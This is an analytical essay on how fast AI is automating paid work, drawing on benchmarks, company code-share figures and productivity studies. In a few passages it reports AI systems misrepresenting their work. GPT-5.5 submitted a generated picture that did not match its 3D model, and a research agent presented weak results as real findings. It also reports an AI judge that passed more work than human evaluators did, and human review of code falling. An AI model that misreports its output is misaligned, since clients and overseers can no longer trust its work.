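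Jones and Liu's results for machines look very different from Jones and Tonetti's. Jones and Tonetti report that Jones and Liu's earlier paper finds little growth in machine productivity at each manufacturing task since 1960. In their own accounting, machines in the motor vehicle industry improved at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

Part of the gap may come from the models' different assumptions about the moment of automation. The model of Aghion and colleagues, which Jones and Liu extended, assumes that machines are equally good at every task they do and are already much cheaper than workers when they take over a task. Under those assumptions, with Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, machines would have improved by only about 0.8% a year, and the switch from workers to machines would account for about 1 percentage point of the 1.2% productivity growth.

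Automation explains most of past productivity growth whether machine productivity rose by 4% a year or by 0.8%, but the two rates imply different futures. If machines could do every task, the economy would reach 30% growth after about 32 years at the higher rate and about 170 years at the lower one. We can't yet tell from history which rate is closer to the truth. Caunedo and Keller (2024), whose work Jones and Tonetti summarise, used the falling price of equipment to measure its improvement. They found that better capital was the main reason workers left agriculture and explained a third of the movement into services. This suggests that better machines mattered a great deal, at least for where people worked.

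In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson reports no net change in the overall level of automation in US jobs over about two decades. Jobs that became more automated showed no consistent change in pay or employment. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti's estimates imply that the human share of tasks fell by about a third between 2000 and 2023.

The two results may be compatible, because Hanson measured how automated jobs are, while Jones and Tonetti followed a fixed list of tasks. When a machine takes over a task completely, the task may drop out of people's jobs, so the remaining jobs look no more automated than before. Hanson also suggests that changes in how people use words may hide a real increase in automation. Still, his result is a reason to doubt that automation was as steady in recent decades as it appears in ChatGPT's estimates.

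### What the record can't show about AI

Bayesian Investor accepts that the human share fell exponentially but argues that AI broke the trend about a decade ago, when AI systems began to learn skills that carry over from one task to another. In this view, the break has not yet had much effect on the economic data. Jones and Tonetti's estimates can't rule out a recent break, because the data for most of their sectors end in 2017 and even the private business series ends in 2023. Software's automation rate did rise substantially over the period they cover, but before today's coding systems existed.

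If x had jumped to 21% in 2023, the human share would have fallen from 19% to about 10% by 2026. Even a rough repeat of the ChatGPT exercise should detect a drop that large. A rise to 4.9%, enough to support 7% growth, would be much harder to detect. The human share would be about 16% in 2026, compared with 18% at the old rate, and ChatGPT's estimates could easily be wrong by more than this two-point difference.

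## Controlled tests: how much paid work AI can complete

Jones and Tonetti's estimates end in 2023, when AI could do very little paid work without help. Researchers have since given AI systems thousands of work tasks and checked the results. If the tasks in such a test were a representative sample of work in the economy, the share that AI fails would be the minimum share people still have to do. The rate at which that share shrinks would be a direct estimate of x, not counting any delay in adoption.

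### The time-horizon trend

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then runs each AI model six times on every task. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

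| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

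Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from three to seven months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) then re-estimated horizons for 14 of its 33 models using a larger set of tasks. Its January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Later, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (2026) gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

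These figures differ partly because they cover different periods. By the table's values, the horizon doubled every 4.6 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, but every 3.4 months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The March correction matters less because a 20% cut is only a third of one doubling. Under Barak's 1/T rule, even a seven-month doubling time would put x above 100% a year, so whether his rule holds matters more than which doubling time is right.

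METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot. The best models are now beyond the range the test can measure reliably, so we can't use it to determine whether the trend has continued since the spring of 2026.

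The horizon is also shorter when a user needs more reliability. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates and expects the same at higher ones. It can't confirm this at 99% because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

A model with a 50% success rate can still be reliable on some tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always succeeds at could hand those over completely, but would otherwise have to check everything.

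### Worker ratings across occupations

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the research group MIT FutureTech tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 62.6% of tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They then used GPT-5 to write examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the work.

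The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written it. A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers met that standard, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

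AI's success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. The estimated slope implies that if AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, it succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope in METR's data and found it four times as steep, which implies a drop from 60% to about 34%. The task lengths at which GPT-5 succeeds 50% and 80% of the time imply an even steeper drop, to about 18%.

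Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because each new model suddenly masters a narrow band of longer tasks. They call the gentle pattern a "rising tide", because performance improves on tasks of all lengths together. In their data, newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

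They considered several explanations for the difference from METR. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changes its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Subject matter doesn't explain it either, since the slope in computer and mathematical occupations is almost the same as the average. The most likely reason is that the tasks are of different kinds. A long report or lesson plan can still be usable with a weak paragraph, but in debugging, one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, and longer tasks have more steps.

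When success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the time horizon, meaning the length of task that models complete at a given success rate, is a poor guide to the human share. In this study, the best models' horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in any of METR's estimates. But success at a typical task has to rise by only about two percentage points to double the horizon, and the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, at least ten times as long. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. In mid-2024, the best models had a horizon of about 1.5 hours at 60% success, but the horizon at 80% never exceeded about five minutes during the study period.

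For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the failure rate, but they don't always do so. They describe progress as even faster at higher standards of quality. That is true of the doubling time, which is 1.6 months for work better than an average worker's. But the failure rate fell more slowly at that standard, taking 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

### Paid freelance projects

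The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI obtained 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a median price of $200 per project. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

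When the test came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard on 10 November with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

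Some of the rise between October and July came from giving the AI more resources. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also reviewed the work and sent it back for revision, which the Center for AI Safety says improves results. A client could use the same tools, so the later scores fairly measure what AI can do, but the rise in scores overstates how much the models themselves improved.

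AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project took a person, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not fit this kind of work. Current models fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of a set of projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, far less than METR's results would suggest. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, so on METR's curve it should have completed about half. Nine months after Opus 4.6's release, Fable 5.2 completed nearly half.

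Both this test and the MIT study record how long work takes people, which allows a rough check on Barak's assumption about task lengths. In the MIT sample, half of the tasks take more than 2.75 hours and a tenth take more than 25. Under the 1/T rule, only about 5% would take more than 25 hours. Freelance project lengths follow a lognormal distribution. Both samples leave out tasks that don't fit into a single brief. The distribution of lengths matters little where length has so little effect on success.

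### Professional assignments and partial credit

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI's work with professionals' finished work in 44 US occupations. OpenAI has since built a second version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. On that version, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). We can't calculate a halving time from this gain without the starting score. The gain would mean about an eighth fewer failures if GPT-6 Astra had failed half of the projects, but nearly a third fewer if it had failed a fifth.

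Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models are most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for comparing models, but a test used to forecast growth needs to include the fields where AI is least useful, because those fields limit total output when σ is below 1.

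Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available points on average. Newer models still do not meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and none met it.

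A score of 65% therefore does not mean that AI can take over 65% of the work, because AI may do most of a task well and still leave a person to find and fix the part that makes the result unusable. Pass-or-fail tests, on the other hand, can understate how much AI helps. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a nearly finished project, even if a freelancer could complete it in an hour. In the MIT study, a score of 4 to 6 means that an answer helps but needs revision. Such answers count as failures, although they may save time.

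### How fast the failed share is shrinking

In the next table, the rates and halving times for the Remote Labor Index are new calculations from the published scores. The halving times for the MIT study are the published ones, and the rates are calculated from them.

| Test and period | Share of tasks AI fails | Rate of decline per year (x) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 to July 2026 | 97.5% to 84.2% | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
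| Remote Labor Index, July to November 2026 | 84.2% to 58.7% | 1.1 | 8 months |
| Remote Labor Index, whole period | 97.5% to 58.7% | 0.49 | 17 months |
| Remote Labor Index, whole period, without Fable 5.2 | 97.5% to 78.7% | 0.21 | 3.4 years |
| MIT study, mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | varies with task length | 0.25 to 0.32 | 2.2 to 2.8 years |

Every halving time in the table is longer than the horizon's doubling time of three to seven months, and most are several times longer. These tests therefore don't support Barak's fast scenario, in which the two are equal. But even the slowest rates are about 12 times Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate and roughly equal to the x of 21% that explosive growth requires at σ = 0.3. If all tasks in the economy behaved like these, and firms used AI wherever it succeeded, Barak's condition would hold with a large enough x.

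The rate for the whole period of the Remote Labor Index drops by more than half if one model, Fable 5.2, is left out. The sample is also small, at 240 projects, so chance alone could move a score of 41.3% by about six points in either direction. Welingelichte Kringen quotes the Center for AI Safety as saying that the score doubles every three months. That fits the results so far, but we can learn little from it about the human share, because going from 2.5% to 5% hardly changes the number of projects left for people, and a score of 41.3% can double only once more before it nears 100%.

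We also can't tell yet whether the fall is exponential. Most observed tasks in the MIT study have success rates between 44% and 67%, a range in which an S-shaped curve looks almost like a straight line. If success kept rising by 8 to 10 points a year from 70%, AI would complete every task within about four years. Mertens and colleagues instead use a curve that flattens, and project success of 88% to 97% by 2030. Their formula multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year, so the failure rate falls exponentially once failures are rare. The exponential fall in their forecast therefore comes from their choice of curve, which the data don't yet confirm.

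The study describes its forecast as an upper bound because the computing power behind AI may not keep growing at its past pace. But its newest models date from August 2025, so it misses the improvement that the Remote Labor Index recorded in 2026.

### From test scores to the automated share

In the autumn of 2025, the best models could do about 70% of the tasks in the MIT study and 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Neither figure measures the automated share of the economy. In the MIT study, researchers gave the models all the facts and asked for written answers of no more than 700 words. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which require dozens of decisions, several kinds of software and a set of files that are consistent with one another. These projects are closer to finished products, but much paid work consists of smaller pieces.

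Both tests also use tidier tasks than ordinary work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores rise, but they warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can automate a whole profession. METR makes a similar point about its own tasks, which resemble work for a new employee or contractor who knows nothing about the project. In its experiments, AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

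The tests leave out a lot of work. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and work whose success takes months to judge. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The MIT study excludes the 37.4% of occupational tasks for which GPT-4 rated a language model as little use.

Suppose that AI can do none of the excluded tasks and that all tasks count equally. With 70% success on the included tasks, people would still do about 56% of all tasks. If success rose to between 88% and 97% by 2030, as Mertens and colleagues project, people would still do 39% to 45%. The human share would fall by roughly 5% to 8% a year, instead of the 25% to 32% measured on the included tasks alone, and would soon level off near 37%, the share of tasks excluded. This calculation overstates AI's share, because many of the included tasks are only partly text. The occupational catalogue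 also doesn't weight tasks by pay, so the true level could be higher or lower.

Changes in the tests make trends harder to interpret. METR's new task set raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. The Remote Labor Index kept the same projects but changed the tools and budgets.

AI also has to be cheaper than a person, even after counting the cost of its failures. If Fable 5 used its full $150 limit on every freelance project and succeeded at 15.8% of them, each success would cost about $950, more than the average project price of $633. Actual spending was lower because many runs finished within the limit. These costs are falling quickly. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. Even if the AI were free, someone would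 still have to check which deliverables are good.

### Delay or slowdown

Several of these results support Barak's view that the messiness of real work delays automation without reducing its rate of progress. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates at 50% and 80% reliability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends with different starting levels, though the data were less robust. In the MIT study, newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length.

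If the handicap is constant, it causes only a short delay. A tenfold reduction in the horizon equals 3.3 doublings, which take 10 months at METR's fastest doubling time and 23 months at its slowest. The nine months between Opus 4.6's release and Fable 5.2's score on freelance projects are consistent with a delay of that size, though one comparison can't show that the delay is constant.

However, the handicap would have to be the same for all kinds of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Work where AI's horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software would lag by ten doublings, or more than three years if the horizon doubles every four months and nearly six if it doubles every seven. The human share would then shrink more slowly across the whole economy than in any one field, because AI would reach the fields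 at different times.

Checking AI's work also slows the fall, because the time it takes does not shrink in proportion to AI's failures. If a person reviews every piece of AI work, spending 10% of the time needed to do it from scratch, and then redoes every failure, human time cannot fall below that 10%, however rarely AI fails.

| Tasks AI gets right | Human time left if checking is free | Human time left if checking takes 10% |
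|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 15% |

Failures fall by about half from each row to the next, but human time, including checking, falls by 40%, then 33%, then 25%. It eventually levels off at the 10% needed for checking. People could get below 10% by checking only a sample of the work or by letting AI check it.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its results matched human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, the judge was more lenient than the human evaluators. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while they passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while they passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator that did not match its crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge did rank the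 models in nearly the right order, and AI critics already improve work before a client sees it, but a client who relied on this judge would have accepted more than twice as many projects as the human evaluators did.

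## Observation: what happens where AI already does much of the work

Software development is the best place to see what happens once AI does a large part of the work, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record every change they make. AI companies have gone furthest in using AI, since much of their research consists of writing and running software and they can use their newest models before anyone else.

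### How fast the human share of code has fallen

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated about a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. The share had reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code.

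Anthropic has since published an index covering all its AI research and development. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

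The next table converts these figures into automation rates, taking "low single digits" to mean 3%.

| Work | Period | Share not done or led by AI | Automation rate (x) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | October 2024 to autumn 2025 | 75% to 50% | 0.4 | 20 months |
| New code at Google | autumn 2025 to April 2026 | 50% to 25% | 1.4 | 6 months |
| Merged code at Anthropic | February 2025 to May 2026 | 97% to under 20% | at least 1.3 | under 7 months |
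| AI research and development at Anthropic | February to August 2026 | 99% to 74% | 0.6 | 14 months |

All these rates are well above the 21% a year that explosive growth requires at σ = 0.3, and Google's recent rate matches Barak's fast scenario. But the companies did the measuring themselves, and Google's rates are based on only three round numbers.

Anthropic's index also relies on Claude's judgement of its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each one, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because staff already relied heavily on Claude in July, the sample may over-represent the kinds of work that suit it.

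The rate also depends on which level counts as automation. More than 90% of the work is at or above the level where AI does large chunks under close direction. None of it is fully autonomous, so people still have a part in every task, and x is zero if only full autonomy counts.

Lines of code are even weaker evidence about tasks. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, and writing code is only part of that work. AI can also raise its share of the code by adding to what people write instead of replacing it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. People probably write less by hand than this suggests, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code and other tools generate part of the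 rest. Still, an 80% share of the code doesn't mean that human work fell by 80%. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what developers produced at each stage between typing code and shipping a product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed.

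A commit is a saved bundle of related changes. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they join the main code, and a release is a version packaged for users. The middle column below gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line as the developer types to agents that work alone. The last column is calculated from the middle one, assuming developers work the same hours as before.

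| Output | Level after adopting AI | Human time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6% of the old level |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 26% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 36% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 67% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 77% |

From June 2022, when the first of these tools came out, to the end of 2025, when the data end, human time per line of code fell at a rate of about 81% a year, but human time per release fell at only about 7.5% a year. Time per release is closer to what matters for growth. Its rate of decline is roughly twice the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for software publishing before AI, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

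Even these totals call for caution, because Demirer and colleagues add together effects they estimated on different groups of developers. The release figure also leaves out the agents that work alone, which can't issue releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage below with human work, so much more code adds little if people don't have more time to review and assemble it. They estimate σ from the effects of the earliest tools, which only helped with typing code. Those tools raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%. A σ of 0.25 fits best, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

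This is one of the few estimates of σ that comes from AI in use, but it is rough because the model fits two parameters to only five data points and assumes that σ is the same at every stage. The estimate also depends on how much of the gain disappears right after the first stage. If AI simply makes code longer, part of that drop isn't real and the true σ is higher. Demirer and colleagues answer that developers using these early tools had to accept or reject each suggestion, which limits padding but doesn't rule it out.

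When fitted to the early tools, the model underpredicts the effect of interactive agents on files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds, probably because agents also took over part of the work at those later stages. The bottleneck therefore moved closer to the finished product as AI improved.

A finished product also needs users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months, in Apple's app store or the others they studied. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. People also have only so much time for apps, which limits demand however cheap programming becomes. The data exclude software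 that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the paper presents its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

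By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI's work. That leaves about four a month without the label, compared with 21 before, so developers had handed over most of the work of writing code to AI. If writing code had been the whole job, output could have risen tenfold under Barak's limit.

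Some of the doubling had other causes. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

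The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The extra code then had to pass through review. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

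Human checking limits how far human time can fall only if people keep doing it. This company reduced its checking, and the visible harm so far is small, since developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes. That measure doesn't capture security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain, so problems may appear later.

Human review is also declining in public AI research code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). At least 17% of pull requests now show traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, human review fell below 30%.

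AI can help reviewers too. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results do not suggest that AI review removes the problem of volume, though teams with too much to review may be more likely to adopt it.

### Research without a fixed target

Researchers also have to choose questions and decide whether an answer is good enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

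The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, it added caveats and carried on. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unspent. A repeat of one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

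Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores.

Anthropic reports a much better result from an experiment with a fixed target. It asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of a known performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents seem to do far better when they can measure their progress with a score.

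Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at points where a researcher had made a poor choice. A separate Claude model with access to the session's outcome rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At points where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

People remain heavily involved in longer tasks as well. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Anthropic reported that month that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Even if it did that quarter at no cost and without supervision, research could go only about 1.3 times as fast under Barak's limit, or 1.8 times if the company moved the freed budget to the remaining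 tasks. If weak links limit research, we should therefore expect a speed-up of less than two.

Staff perceive a larger gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Both findings can also be true, because employees can produce four times as much on their own projects while the company still waits for the same training runs.

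### Bottleneck, delay or poor measurement

Some of the gap between code and output comes from poor measurement. Counting lines of code overstates AI's contribution if its code is long-winded. Counting releases may understate it, because a release with fifty new features counts the same as one with five. But neither problem explains why reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied had twice as much to read.

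Delay accounts for some of the rest. At that company, the effect of AI grew from a factor of 1.51 three months after adoption to 1.99 after nine months. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. Many firms depend on old software, so they may wait longer for the same benefit.

The two studies of software give different explanations for why the gain grows. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect declined and then levelled off for months, before rising sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In the study by He and colleagues, output rises with a developer's accumulated use of AI, but they can't separate this from improvements in the models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an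 effect as the real ones. If better models drive the gain, it reaches every existing user soon after a release, whereas if practice drives it, each new firm has to spend most of a year learning.

Bottlenecks fit the overall pattern best, because gains shrink at almost every step towards the finished product and work piles up where people still have to approve it. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck at the company too. If delay were the whole explanation, releases would eventually catch up with commits, but between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, interactive agents had raised commits by 109% and releases by only 20%. That is a short time to judge by, and the bottlenecks have already moved once. For now, though, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much software work is automated.

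### The wider economy

Across the US economy, adoption is much slower. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The share not using it fell at a rate of about 7.5% a year, which would halve it in nine years. A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little of its work. If the 22% were of typical size and handed over a fifth of their work on average, AI would be doing about 4% of all work.

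Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by whether people delegate a task to the AI or work on it together. In the first edition, 57% of use was collaborative and 43% was delegation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that delegation made up 77% of use among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software.

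Anthropic reported in January 2026 that collaboration still made up just over half of conversations in the Claude chat app. That share had hardly changed, although METR's time horizon for the best Claude model had risen about fivefold during 2025. This may be because people bring harder problems as AI improves, and harder problems need more discussion. The share also covers only the work that people bring to Claude, so it would stay the same if twice as many people used Claude in the same way, even though the human share of all work would fall.

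The tasks people delegate to AI are growing more slowly than the tasks it can do. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and estimated the value of each task from freelance job postings. The typical task became about 25% more valuable. Over the same seven months, AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) would have more than tripled if it doubled every four months. Price and length are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers leave much of the new capability unused.

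Unused capability could produce a burst of automation later. Suppose AI can do 60% of tasks but firms use it for only 10%, so people still do 90%. If firms caught up over three years, the human share would fall to 40% and x would average 27% a year, even if AI stopped improving. That is above the 21% threshold for explosive growth, but it would end once firms had caught up. A few years of very fast automation would therefore not establish a lasting exponential fall.

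### When AI takes over a chain of tasks

Firms may also automate in jumps because the benefit of automating one task depends on whether the tasks next to it are automated. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does a single step between human steps, a person must check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result, so each added step saves work without adding another check. However, a longer chain of AI steps is more likely to fail at some step.

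Suppose a job has four steps that each take a person an hour, and checking a result takes 45 minutes however many steps produced it. If the result is wrong, the person asks AI to redo all of those steps and checks again. The next table shows which arrangement takes the least time at different levels of reliability.

| AI's success rate on each step | Cheapest arrangement | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
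| 50% | a person does every step | 4 hours |
| 60% | a person does every step | 4 hours |
| 70% | two chains of two steps | 3.1 hours |
| 80% | one chain of four steps | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | one chain of four steps | 1.1 hours |

Raising reliability from 50% to 60% saves no time, but raising it from 70% to 80% saves over an hour. At 70%, giving AI a single step would waste time, because the repeated checks would take 64 minutes on average, but giving it two steps together is worthwhile. A step can therefore move to AI even though a person would do it faster if it were handled separately. Steady improvement in AI can leave the share of work done by people unchanged for a while and then reduce it abruptly.

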